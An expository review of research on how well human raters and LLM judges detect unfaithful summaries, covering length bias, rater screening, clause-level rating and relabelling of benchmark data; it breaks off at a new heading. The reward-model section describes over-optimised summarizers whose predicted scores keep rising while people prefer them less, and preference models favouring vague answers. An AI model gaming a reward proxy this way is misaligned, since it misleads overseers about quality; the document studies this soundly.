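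In the two experiments in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, a hard-to-read font made people more likely to notice that a question named the wrong person, but less likely to answer correctly when the question contained no error. A rating procedure that only makes readers more suspicious could likewise lead them to miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms.

Expert knowledge reduces the Moses illusion but does not remove it. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields and told them to watch for errors. One question asked in which US state the "forty-niners" had searched for oil, although they were gold prospectors. The students missed fewer errors in their own field than in the other. They missed some even when the wrong words were in bold and underlined, probably because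 they read the words without comparing them with what they knew.

Doctors who check summaries may make the same mistake with facts they know well, such as the usual dose of a drug. Unlike the students, they have a source to compare the summary with, but it can help only if they look up the detail.

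## Length and general preference in summary ratings

A rater who has the source may still score a summary mainly on how it reads. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) tested this by having crowd workers score the same summaries with and without the source. If the two sets of scores are nearly the same, they may reflect raters' general preferences more than how well each summary represents its source.

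### Scores with and without the article

The study introduced RoSE, a large collection of human ratings. In this part of the collection, 12 systems each summarized the same 100 news articles, and three workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 under each set of instructions. The workers came from Mechanical Turk, had long records of approved tasks and had passed a qualification test. Without the article, they imagined that the text summarized a longer news story and rated how good it seemed. With the article, they rated how well the summary captured the key points and whether it included only those points.

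Two other methods used a human-written reference summary in place of the article. In one, workers rated how similar the system's summary was to the reference. In the other, Liu and colleagues split each reference into single facts, such as "Oscar is Brazilian", and workers checked which of these facts the system's summary contained. The researchers then lowered the score of any summary longer than the reference. The table compares the systems' average scores under the four methods.

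| Method | Correlation with scores given with the article | Correlation with summary length |
|---|---|---|
| Without the article | 0.926 | 0.833 |
| With the article | – | 0.875 |
| Similarity to the reference | −0.247 | −0.550 |
| Facts shared with the reference | −0.093 | −0.296 |

Mostly the same systems scored well whether or not raters saw the article, and in both cases the systems that wrote longer summaries scored higher. When raters compared the summaries with a reference summary instead, the systems that wrote longer summaries scored lower. The references averaged 55 words, shorter than the average summary from any of the 12 systems, so a longer summary usually contained more that the reference lacked.

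Workers could have used the article and still produced the correlation of 0.926. A summary that omits who did what looks poor with or without the source, so a careful reader could arrive at the same ranking either way. Each system's average also combines 300 ratings, which smooths out disagreements about particular summaries. When Liu and colleagues compared the 12 summaries of one article at a time, the average correlation was 0.526.

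They also looked at four workers who had scored about 20 examples. These workers' scores with the article correlated at 0.404 with their own scores without it, but at only 0.188 with other workers' scores with the article. Personal taste therefore predicted a score better than another worker's judgement of the same evidence. Four people are too few for a firm estimate, and some may have remembered their earlier scores.

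Agreement among all the workers was also low. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 without the article and 0.22 with it, although the article should have given them a common basis for judgement. Perhaps they disagreed about which points were important. When they only had to check for single facts, alpha was about 0.75.

### How much of the link is due to length

Both sets of scores rise with length, so length could be the reason they resemble each other. A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures would be related if a third stayed constant. Let *a* be the score without the article, *b* the score with it, and *L* the length:

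partial correlation = (r_ab − r_aL × r_bL) ÷ √((1 − r_aL²) × (1 − r_bL²))

= (0.926 − 0.833 × 0.875) ÷ √((1 − 0.833²) × (1 − 0.875²)) ≈ 0.74

Length therefore explains only part of the link. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on just 12 systems, with a rough 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.93. The same calculation on single-article averages lowers the correlation from 0.526 to about 0.38.

A separate comparison suggests that something besides length also affects ratings. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and BART, a smaller model trained on news summaries, both produced summaries averaging 69.5 words. Workers scored GPT-3's summaries higher than BART's both without the article (3.72 versus 3.58) and with it (3.76 versus 3.52). They scored the human-written references lowest, at 2.85 without the article and 2.94 with it. OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-3 partly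 on outputs that people had rated highly. Liu and colleagues warn that such models may do well in open-ended ratings because their outputs suit raters' general tastes.

One article reported a collision between the Chelsea footballer Oscar and Arsenal's goalkeeper, for which the referee gave no penalty. A summary by BRIO, another system trained on news, contained seven of the nine facts in the reference. GPT-3's contained three, and instead covered television pundits' views on whether the goalkeeper deserved a red card. Workers who saw the article rated GPT-3's summary 4.00 on average and BRIO's 3.33. People can reasonably prefer either summary, depending on whether they think the pundits' views matter.

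None of these scores measures factual accuracy, so a worker could follow the instructions exactly and still give top marks to a summary with a wrong date. The workers who saw the article judged coverage, and a longer summary has room for more of the key points, so some of the correlation with length may reflect sound judgement. Workers without the article could not check coverage and may have taken extra detail as a sign of it.

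### Why length matters for accuracy

A preference for longer summaries can still affect accuracy, because every added claim is another chance to be wrong. If a system gets a share *p* of its claims wrong, and errors occur independently, a summary with *n* claims has this chance of containing at least one:

chance of an error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 3% of claims are wrong, the chance that a summary contains at least one wrong claim is 14% for a summary of 5 claims and 26% for one of 10. Under the strict rule that one unsupported statement makes a summary unfaithful, a system that writes 10-claim summaries would fail nearly twice as often as one that writes 5-claim summaries, even with the same error rate per claim. It would have to halve that rate to about 1.5% to match the system with shorter summaries.

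Real errors are not fully independent. A model that confuses two people may repeat the mistake in several claims, so errors cluster in fewer summaries. A longer summary is still usually more likely to contain an error, and it gives a rater more to check. Yet the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

### A preference that length barely predicts

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found a much weaker link with length. They compared summaries of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles by GPT-3, BRIO and the general-purpose model T0. For each article, three people recruited through Prolific chose the best and worst summaries based on what they would like to see when browsing the web.

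A majority of the three raters chose GPT-3's summary as the best, or joint best, for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones. All three agreed on it for fewer than 30%. GPT-3's CNN summaries were about 9 words longer than BRIO's, but the difference in length correlated only weakly with GPT-3's lead in votes. The correlation was 0.17 for CNN, so length accounted for about 3% of the variation. For the BBC articles, where T0 was the runner-up, the correlation was 0.02.

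This doesn't necessarily contradict the RoSE result. Each summary could get at most three votes, so the votes were noisy, and GPT-3's instructions fixed the number of sentences. Liu and colleagues averaged many more ratings and compared systems with average lengths from 55 to 78 words, which makes a modest preference easier to detect. The CNN analysis also left out T0, whose summaries were only about 40 words long, against 68 for GPT-3's. People often gave shortness as a reason for choosing T0's summaries as the worst.

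The effect of length may also depend on the type of text. In *DecipherPref* (2023), an analysis of what influences people's choices between summaries, evaluators tended to favour longer summaries of news, but the preference was less obvious for Reddit posts.

Goyal and colleagues told people to check the facts and mark down inaccurate summaries, but did not collect a separate rating for accuracy. Some people clearly did check, because those who chose BRIO's summary of a BBC article as the worst often said it contained misleading or incorrect information. When the researchers read GPT-3's summaries, they rarely found factual errors, even though automatic checkers often gave those summaries low scores.

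But they did not publish a count of errors, and small errors are easy to overlook. In one of their examples, the article says four men had completed what they "hope will be a world record" for playing a board game, and that nobody had yet ratified it. GPT-3's summary says they had completed a world record. In another, the article mentions speculation about why Donald Trump might have wanted to keep classified documents. The summary attributes the speculation to his former attorney general, William Barr, though the quoted passage does not. Two examples can't show how common such errors were, but they show that a strong overall preference does not establish that summaries are faithful.

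### Training raters to judge preferences

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI put much more work into their raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They wanted to train models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. In an earlier project of this kind, raters had liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. New raters then did paid practice, sometimes with immediate feedback showing which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before each comparison, raters wrote down how they understood the summaries without seeing the post, which exposed unclear wording that the post would have clarified. They then picked the better summary and marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. Raters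 could discuss hard cases in a shared chat room or on video calls. The team dismissed the weakest raters.

On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so these figures correspond to Cohen's kappas of roughly 0.54 and 0.46. When researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Because the team selected raters partly for agreeing with the researchers, the 77% shows that the raters had learned the researchers' preferences, but not that either group caught the factual errors.

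The instructions listed six qualities and gave more weight to those near the top. Accuracy was third, after essence and clarity, and conciseness was fifth. These qualities can conflict. In one example, a bride-to-be wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a dress, partly because her mother had left when she was 14. One summary said she had doubts about whether to try on dresses, which she never said. The other mentioned only that she thought she would turn into "a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law.

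Four of seven raters chose the first summary, which contains an error. Their choice was defensible, because Stiennon and colleagues say the second summary misses the main point, though they call it entirely accurate. Even its accuracy is debatable, because the writer feared that she might cry but did not say she expected to. The researchers picked this example because it was difficult, so it isn't typical.

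The raters also scored news summaries, where a preference for longer text helped accurate summaries score higher. They gave the first three sentences of an article, used as a summary, an average of 6.23 out of 7 for overall quality, compared with 5.54 for the human-written reference summary. The copied sentences were about 50% longer (475 characters compared with 314).

The estimated share of the gap that comes from length depends on which set of texts the calculation uses. Among the copied texts, an extra 100 characters went with a score 0.34 points higher. At that rate, shortening the copied texts to 314 characters would lower their score to 5.68 and remove about 80% of the gap. Among the references, an extra 100 characters went with a score only 0.14 points higher. At that rate, lengthening the references would raise their score to about 5.77 and remove only a third of the gap.

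The researchers then reread 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the copied sentences, and generally agreed with the raters. In 13, the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it added information that was not in the article, so these raters had noticed unsupported content and penalized it. Gillick and Liu's crowd workers also preferred copied opening sentences, but the experts in that study did not.

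### What models learn from these preferences

To train a summarizer, Stiennon and colleagues first trained a reward model, a program that gives each summary a score, *r*, so that higher-scoring summaries are the ones people would choose. It predicts the choice between summaries A and B as follows:

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The researchers then trained the summarizer to write text that the reward model scores highly. This step can turn a slight preference among raters into a consistent pattern in the summaries. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal summaries 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score the longer one higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. A summarizer that only maximized the score would write the longer version every time.

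Stiennon and colleagues limited this effect by subtracting a penalty when the summarizer moved away from its original behaviour. In their main runs the penalty had a weight of 0.05. In theory, the best balance between score and penalty multiplies the original odds of writing the longer version by:

e^(0.41 ÷ 0.05) = (0.6 ÷ 0.4)²⁰ ≈ 3,300

Training may stop well short of that balance, and a real reward model responds to many qualities besides length. But the result was in the expected direction, since the trained models tended to write summaries near the upper end of the target range of 24 to 48 tokens (the word pieces that models process).

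Length explained some of the improvement, but not most of it. After adjusting for length, the models' win rate against human-written summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, and the larger model still won about 65% of comparisons. Length accounted for about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

The reward model favoured length more than people did. In one test, raters made small edits to improve summaries. When an edit shortened the summary, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Across all edits, the rates were almost equal, at 84.1% for people and 82.8% for the model. The reward model was much better at detecting a serious factual error. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original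 higher 97.2% of the time.

Training on preferences also showed no sign of making these summaries less accurate. On a seven-point scale, raters scored summaries from the preference-trained models higher than those from the imitation-trained models for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, with the clearest gain in coverage. The strict accuracy instructions allowed at most 5 points if a summary contained anything absent from the post. But these scores came from the project's own raters, who may have missed errors.

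In experiments with an earlier reward model, pushing the training further improved the summaries at first and then made them worse, even though their predicted scores kept rising. Eventually, people preferred the summaries with lower predicted scores. The penalty for departing from the original model also guards against this.

### Newer evidence on length and style

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern general chatbot answers or other generated texts, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries. They also show that length is hard to separate from quality. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers produced texts at several levels of quality, and the better text was longer in 99.3% of pairs. Human raters chose the better text only 66.9% of the time, so they often preferred the shorter one.

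Twelve raters then returned and made 300 judgements comparing the best texts with new, long alternatives. This comparison still could not isolate a preference for length, because the longer texts could also differ in substance. RoSE has the same problem, because its longer summaries may have covered more of the article.

Automatic preference models can also have biases that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the models' choices with people's on features including length, jargon and vagueness. In one example, people preferred an answer with specific technical details, while the preference model chose one that listed broad topics. The researchers did not recruit raters through Prolific for the comparisons on vagueness because many of the questions required specialist knowledge. A summarizer trained to score well with such a model might make fewer checkable mistakes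 because it makes fewer specific claims.

The preference for length also varies by language and by judge. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of language models as judges, people preferred longer responses most often in Hindi, in 85.6% of comparisons for relevance. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B by 1.9 points less. When people called a comparison a tie and a model did not, the model chose the longer response 68.7% of the time.

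## How the rating procedure changes what raters find

Raters' general liking for a text influences their judgements most when they give a single score to the whole summary. Researchers have tried asking narrower questions, replacing scores with choices, screening raters more strictly and showing them summaries in pairs. Nearly all of these experiments measured agreement between raters, and few could show whether raters found more of the real errors.

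### One score or many small verdicts

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found only 44 in which people rated the long summaries. In 37 of these, raters judged each summary as a whole, and in 6 they judged sentences or other small units. To compare the two approaches, Krishna and colleagues had 120 summaries rated both ways.

In the first method, three raters gave each story summary a score from 1 to 100 and each medical summary a score from 1 to 5. In the second, three other raters marked whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the percentage of clauses they marked as supported. The table shows how far the raters' scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale. The last row covers medical summaries from systems that the researchers had prevented from copying six words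 in a row from the source.

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Medical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Medical papers, less copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Raters agreed much more closely on a summary's score when they worked clause by clause, which makes the scores more useful for testing automatic checkers. On the medical summaries, the average margin of uncertainty in the correlation between checkers and raters fell from 0.35 to 0.15. But both methods ranked the systems in the same order, and nobody had an independent list of the wrong clauses, so the comparison doesn't show that clause-level raters were more accurate.

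Part of the improvement comes from averaging. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and each rater misjudges 10% of them at random. The standard deviation of the raters' scores is then:

100 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 20) ≈ 6.7

This is about the same as the figure for the stories, although each rater misjudges two clauses in an average summary. The mistakes fall on different clauses and largely cancel out in the total. Agreement on single clauses is a harder test, and all three raters gave the same verdict on 82% of the story clauses and 74% of the medical ones, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.53. Three raters who each misjudged 10% of clauses at random would be unanimous on 73%.

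The two methods also used different raters. Two of the three people who scored whole medical summaries had PhDs in biomedical fields, while the clause-level raters were less specialized. The clause-level raters still agreed with one another more closely, so the method probably mattered more than the raters' backgrounds, though the experiment can't separate the two effects. Clause verdicts also show where the suspected error is, so someone else can check it.

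### Checking part of a summary

Judging every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues tested how much the results would change if each rater judged only a random selection of clauses. They drew random subsets from the ratings they already had. With half the clauses, the ranking of summaries had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full ranking, which means that roughly 89% to 95% of pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the full results include the judgements in the subset.

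Halving the number of judgements increased the spread between raters by 30% to 40%. This is about what we would expect, since the random part of the spread should grow by 41% (a factor of √2) if the judgements are independent. When raters judged 30% of the clauses or fewer, their scores for the medical summaries varied more than the whole-summary scores did.

Partial checking is riskier when errors are rare. Suppose one of a summary's 20 clauses contains an error, and each of three raters checks ten clauses chosen independently at random. Even if raters catch every error they see, each has only a 50% chance of catching this one. The chance that at least one rater catches it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, but the chance that at least two do is only 50%. A procedure that counts an error only when two raters mark it would miss the error half the time. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this weakness,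 but say that the systems of the time made so many errors that it didn't matter. Partial checking can work well for ranking such systems, but it is a poor way to certify that a particular summary has no errors.

### Highlighting the evidence

Krishna and colleagues measured accuracy when they tested whether highlighting passages in the source helps raters. They took clauses from human-written story summaries and planted errors in 50 of them by swapping names or adding negations. Raters judged these and 50 unaltered clauses with no highlights, with highlights chosen by a program, or with highlights chosen by the researchers.

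Accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with either kind. Highlights saved time at first. For the first five clauses of a summary, raters took a median of 116 seconds per clause without highlights, 85 with the program's and 60 with the researchers'. Over all clauses, they took 41 seconds without highlights, 48 with the program's and 40 with the researchers'. Krishna and colleagues think raters got to know the story as they worked and then no longer needed the highlights.

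Accuracy was already at 93%, which left little room for improvement, and swapped names are easier to find than a subtle change of meaning. But the raters' comments on real machine-generated summaries suggest a more general limit. Highlights helped least when a clause was unsupported, because the source had no passage to highlight. Nearly all the raters searched the text for keywords and said they had to read the whole source first.

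### Scores and forced choices

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, kept the unit of judgement the same and changed the rating scale. Mechanical Turk workers judged summaries of 100 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, with four summaries of each article, each from a different system. In one version, workers scored each summary for accuracy from 1 to 5. In the other, best-worst scaling, they chose the most and least accurate of the four. Those two choices settle five of the six pairwise comparisons, all except the one between the middle two.

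Tang and colleagues measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which shows how far workers agreed on individual summaries, and split-half reliability, which shows whether the procedure would rank the systems the same way with different workers. To calculate split-half reliability, they divided the judgements into two independent groups and correlated the systems' results between the groups. They also tried a 10-point scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which workers rated the size of the gap between the best and worst summaries.

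| Method | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | 0.044 | 0.456 | 0.220 | 0.928 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 0.129 | 0.514 | 0.295 | 0.949 |
| Best and worst | 0.158 | 0.877 | 0.248 | 0.903 |
| Best and worst, with size of gap | 0.293 | 0.925 | 0.306 | 0.930 |

On CNN/DailyMail, best-worst scaling, in which raters choose the best and worst summaries, had nearly double the split-half reliability of the 5-point scale, but on XSum it made little difference. The four systems were almost equally accurate on CNN/DailyMail, with average scores between 3.86 and 4.02 out of 5, so small changes in the scores could reorder them. When 43 workers repeated some of their ratings a week later, their scores on the 5-point scale changed by an average of 0.92, nearly six times the gap between the best and worst systems. A worker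 using this scale can also give every good summary a 5, whereas best-worst scaling makes them look for a difference.

On XSum, the averages ran from 2.79 to 3.43, with BERTSUM well behind the other three systems. Almost any method will find a system that is clearly worse. The correlation of 0.928 covers only four systems, so one outlier can account for most of it, and it doesn't prove that workers could reliably order the other three.

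Tang and colleagues tested only reliability, which a forced choice could raise without making raters more accurate. If all four summaries are faithful, a worker still has to call one the worst and may choose the shortest or the clumsiest. Other workers with similar tastes would choose the same one. Best-worst scaling also can't give an error rate, since the best of four summaries may still contain a serious mistake.

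Agreement on individual summaries was still low. With best-worst scaling, workers disagreed on where to place 75% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 70% of the XSum ones, compared with about 84% if three workers had chosen at random. The method is therefore better suited to comparing systems than to deciding whether a particular summary is accurate.

### Screening out inattentive workers

*Real-World Summarization* took many of the usual precautions with the crowd workers who checked its hotel highlights. It ran three pilot studies, recruited native English speakers with good records and encouraged them to search the hotel descriptions for keywords. Each worker judged eight highlights and two attention checks with obvious errors, one of which described views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Workers who passed the checks earned a bonus of £4.60 an hour on top of the basic £8.

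Only 24% passed, and specialists found no error in just over half of the marked passages they reviewed. Workers also rarely marked the same passages. Even when the type of error didn't have to match, agreement between two groups of workers was 0.34 for longer descriptions and 0.28 for shorter ones, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical marks).

The task may have been part of the problem. In an earlier round, raters only had to say whether a highlight contained a hallucination, a contradiction, both or neither, and there was one attention check. After the researchers removed everyone who failed it, 19 to 22 of the 30 judgements on each highlight remained, which suggests that about two-thirds passed. The specialists chose which passages to review by type of error, not by whether the worker had passed the attention check, so their review can't show how many false alarms stricter screening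 would have prevented.

### Workers who agree with each other

Attention checks remove people who don't read, but passing them is only weak evidence that someone judges well. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, used a much stricter process. They started with 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers studied definitions and examples of six qualities, including faithfulness, and explained the task in their own words. They then judged three summaries, and the researchers compared the workers' answers with their own.

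Despite their records, 62 of the 200 failed an attention check. Only 26 passed the test, which allowed at most one mistake. They could then take on an hour-long task, scoring 40 summaries on how well they captured the important points, and 12 finished it. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker found. It still let through one worker who had submitted most of their scores in less time than it takes to read the articles.

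In the final test, workers compared a system's summary with a reference summary and scored how much of the information in each also appeared in the other. Eight of the 12 workers completed it. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who had not been screened. Discarding unscreened workers after they had given their ratings was less efficient than screening workers beforehand. A statistical filter could raise the unscreened workers' alpha to 0.754, but it removed so many of them that 12 of the 30 tasks had no ratings left. Higher agreement is also to be expected from such a filter, because it relies on how workers' answers compare with each other.

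Screening clearly improved agreement, but Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that it improved accuracy. On 50 questions, the screened workers' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores. The 95% interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. (The usual formula for 50 independent scores would give roughly −0.25 to 0.31, so the published interval may be based on fewer data points.) The experts were also an imperfect standard, since their agreement with one another had an alpha of 0.52.

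On one of the 50 questions, two groups of workers agreed on a wrong answer. The reference summary said it was rare to have a chief executive who doesn't speak to the press, while the system's summary read "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." The screened workers' median score was 5 out of 5, meaning that everything in the system's summary also appeared in the reference. Workers from CloudResearch, a separate recruitment service, also gave it 5, but the experts gave it 1. Both groups of workers may have misunderstood the question in the same way.

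This question resembles a judgement of faithfulness, with a short reference in place of the source. But after the entry test, none of the tasks asked the screened workers to check a summary's accuracy against an article. A better screening test for that work would have them do such checks. Krishna and colleagues gave nine freelancers clauses from story summaries, half of them with planted errors, and hired the six who judged at least 85% correctly. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 62% on the same kind of test, where guessing would give 50%. Passing such a test shows only that a rater can find errors like the planted ones.

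### Agreement on the exact words

Raters can agree that a text contains an error without agreeing on what it is. In *RAGTruth* (2024), Niu, Wu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses from six language models that had been given source material. The responses included news summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses. The raters had bachelor's degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. Two raters independently marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third review followed if their marks differed considerably.

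The two raters agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of the marked spans, before any correction for chance. According to the final labels, 43.1% of responses contained a hallucination. If each rater flagged about that share, chance agreement on responses would be 0.431² + 0.569², or about 0.51, and kappa would be about 0.83. The same calculation isn't possible for spans, because there is no fixed list of spans that raters could have marked.

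In one example from Niu and colleagues, 3D ultrasounds are, according to the source, best done between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, with the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer gives 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". One rater might mark the numbers as wrong and another the word "best", although both have noticed the same problem. Two raters might also reject a long response for different errors, each missing the one the other found. They would be counted as agreeing on the response, which would hide both misses.

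These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Krishna and colleagues, who got better agreement from smaller units. Krishna and colleagues compared total scores, in which differences over single clauses partly cancel out. They also gave every rater the same clauses to judge, so nobody had to decide where an error began and ended. Niu and colleagues' figures combine all three types of text, so they can't show whether raters did better or worse on summaries. The study also didn't compare these raters with less educated ones, so we can't tell whether their degrees improved agreement or accuracy.

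### Summaries in matched pairs

The highest agreement comes from *LongNovel* (2026), in which raters saw a faithful summary beside an unfaithful one. It is a test set for automatic checkers, with sources of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. The set is partly based on Chinese novel summaries that sixteen specialists in Chinese language and literature wrote and revised. Two researchers in natural language processing then checked 204 summaries in pairs against the source, with no time limit. They had to say whether each summary contained a hallucination and, if so, identify the sentence and explain the error.

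The raters' kappa for whether a summary contained a hallucination was 0.902. If half the summaries were faithful, this corresponds to disagreement on 10 of the 204. Kappa ranged from 0.82 for events in the wrong order to 1.00 for invented events and for wrong numbers, relationships and causes. Some categories are small; only 14 summaries contained a wrong relationship.

A matched pair makes the task easier mainly because the differences show a rater where to look. One pair in the dataset summarizes Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. In the faithful version, Fanny persuades her husband to give his sisters nothing, and Elinor becomes attached to Edward Ferrars. In the other, Fanny persuades him to provide for them generously, and Elinor becomes attached to Robert Ferrars. A rater who compares the two can immediately see which two points to look up. A rater who saw only the second version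 would have to treat every statement as a possible error, and could miss "Robert Ferrars" because the name fits the setting.

Knowing that one of the two is wrong also helps. Suppose a rater feels some degree of doubt about every summary, that this doubt varies along a bell curve, and that an error raises it by an average of *d* standard deviations. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the rater's chances of being right are:

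one summary at a time = Φ(d ÷ 2)

choosing the unfaithful one of a pair = Φ(d ÷ √2)

If a rater's sensitivity to errors, *d*, is 1.5, the rater is right about 77% of the time when judging single summaries and 86% of the time when choosing the more accurate of two. The rater is no better at noticing errors in pairs, but doesn't have to decide how much doubt is enough to reject a summary. Two raters with different thresholds would disagree about single summaries but could still make the same choice in a pair.

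*LongNovel* has no comparison group that judged the summaries one at a time, so it can't show how much the pairs helped. The researchers' experience and unlimited time may also have helped. The reported figures measure agreement, not how often the researchers identified the errors correctly. Even with pairs, the crowd workers in Falke and colleagues' experiment sometimes chose the wrong sentence. Pairing is useful for checking the labels in a test set, where researchers can create both versions, but someone checking a new summary usually has no faithful version to compare it with.

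## Rechecking human judgements with second raters and AI models

Most tests of automatic checkers reuse labels that other people collected years earlier. Rechecking every label by hand would be slow, so researchers now have language models judge the same texts and ask people to review only the labels that a model disagrees with. This second review is called adjudication, and a language model that rates texts in place of a person is called an LLM judge.

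### Disputed labels in SummEval and QAGS

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the 1,600 summaries in *SummEval* and the 235 in QAGS-C, another set of news summaries, starting from the yes-or-no labels in *TRUE*. Under those labels, a *SummEval* summary counts as faithful only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency. A QAGS-C summary counts as unfaithful if at least two of the three raters who judged a sentence rejected it.

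GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then read every article and summary. Each model gave a reason for its verdict and copied the first unsupported words it found, if any. At least one model's verdict differed from the label on 41 QAGS-C summaries and 242 *SummEval* ones. Two adjudicators reviewed all 41 and the first 100 of the 242.

When the two models agreed with each other but not with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 87% of *SummEval* cases (55 of 63) and 71% of QAGS-C cases (15 of 21). The table shows how often they did so in each type of dispute, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

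| Dispute | SummEval | QAGS-C |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled faithful, but both models found an error | 34 of 34 | 9 of 10 |
| Labelled faithful, but only Gemini found an error | 20 of 25 | 6 of 6 |
| Labelled faithful, but only GPT-5 Mini found an error | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Labelled unfaithful, but both models passed it | 21 of 29 | 6 of 11 |
| Labelled unfaithful, but only one model passed it | 1 of 10 | 0 of 13 |

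The adjudicators were more likely to overturn a pass than a rejection. They changed the label on 72 of the 78 summaries that the original raters had passed and at least one model had rejected, but on only 28 of the 63 that the raters had rejected and at least one model had passed.

We would expect this pattern if the original raters had missed many errors, because a model can point to the words they overlooked. We would also expect it if the models' reasons persuaded the adjudicators too easily. Some changes may reflect a different standard rather than correct a mistake. Under *TRUE*'s rule, a single expert's score of 4 makes a *SummEval* summary unfaithful, but the adjudicators applied their own definitions of hallucination and may have judged borderline cases differently.

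### What the adjudicators saw

The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, an AI engineer and a research assistant. Neither seems to have worked on hallucination before, although the paper's wording could instead describe the two professors who approved the new labels. Before deciding on each summary, the adjudicators saw its original label, both models' reasons and the words the models quoted.

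This gave the models an advantage, because adjudicators saw a model's argument against one specific phrase but no argument for the original label. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons and quoted words can influence adjudicators.

The adjudicators first worked without seeing each other's decisions, and agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval ones. But both had read the same reasons, so a convincing but wrong reason could have misled them both and raised their agreement.

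The two adjudicators discussed the remaining cases. If they still disagreed, a majority vote of five labels decided: the original label, the two models' verdicts and the two adjudicators' verdicts. So when both models' verdicts differed from the original label and the adjudicators were split, the models' verdict always won by three votes to two. The paper does not report how many cases went to a vote.

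On the new QAGS-C labels, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. The models' own explanations helped to determine the new labels, so these gains are not independent evidence that the models are good judges.

### A blind recheck

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding the models' verdicts. They took 160 examples from each of four *TRUE* datasets. Only one of the four contains summaries, the ones that Maynez and colleagues' trained raters had judged. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, labelled every example. Where their combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example again without seeing the verdict or the label.

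The models' judgements differed from 39.4% of the labels on the summaries, and the researchers concluded that 16.9% of the labels were wrong. They therefore agreed with the models in about 43% of these disagreements, and in about 46% across all four datasets. In Atasoy and colleagues' study, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 83% of the cases where both models' judgements differed from the label.

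Blinding may explain part of this gap, but the two studies also used different models and mostly different texts. Nahum and colleagues included disputes in which the models barely favoured one answer over the other. When the models' confidence exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong, even though the researchers had not seen the models' verdicts. Persuasion therefore can't explain all the label errors that LLM judges help to find.

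The original raters also made mistakes in both directions. They had labelled only 17 of the 160 summaries faithful, but 27 labels were wrong, so at least 10 faithful summaries must have been labelled unfaithful. The two researchers initially agreed on 75.7% of the disputed examples from the four datasets (a kappa of 0.49), and after discussion they agreed on 93.2% (0.85). Of the verdicts they changed, 69.3% went from faithful to unfaithful, usually because one researcher had noticed an error that the other had missed.

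Nobody rechecked the examples where the models agreed with the original labels, so mistakes that the models shared with the raters remain in the labels. This also means that the combined models' score could only rise, since every correction changed a label to match their combined output. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. GPT-4o, which was not used to choose the examples for rechecking, improved from 74% to 83%, so the procedure probably does not explain the whole gain. But GPT-4o may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-4.

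Correcting the labels also changed how the models ranked. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the original kind of labels, fell from second place to eighth out of nine, possibly because it had learned to repeat the raters' mistakes.

### How choosing disputed cases affects agreement

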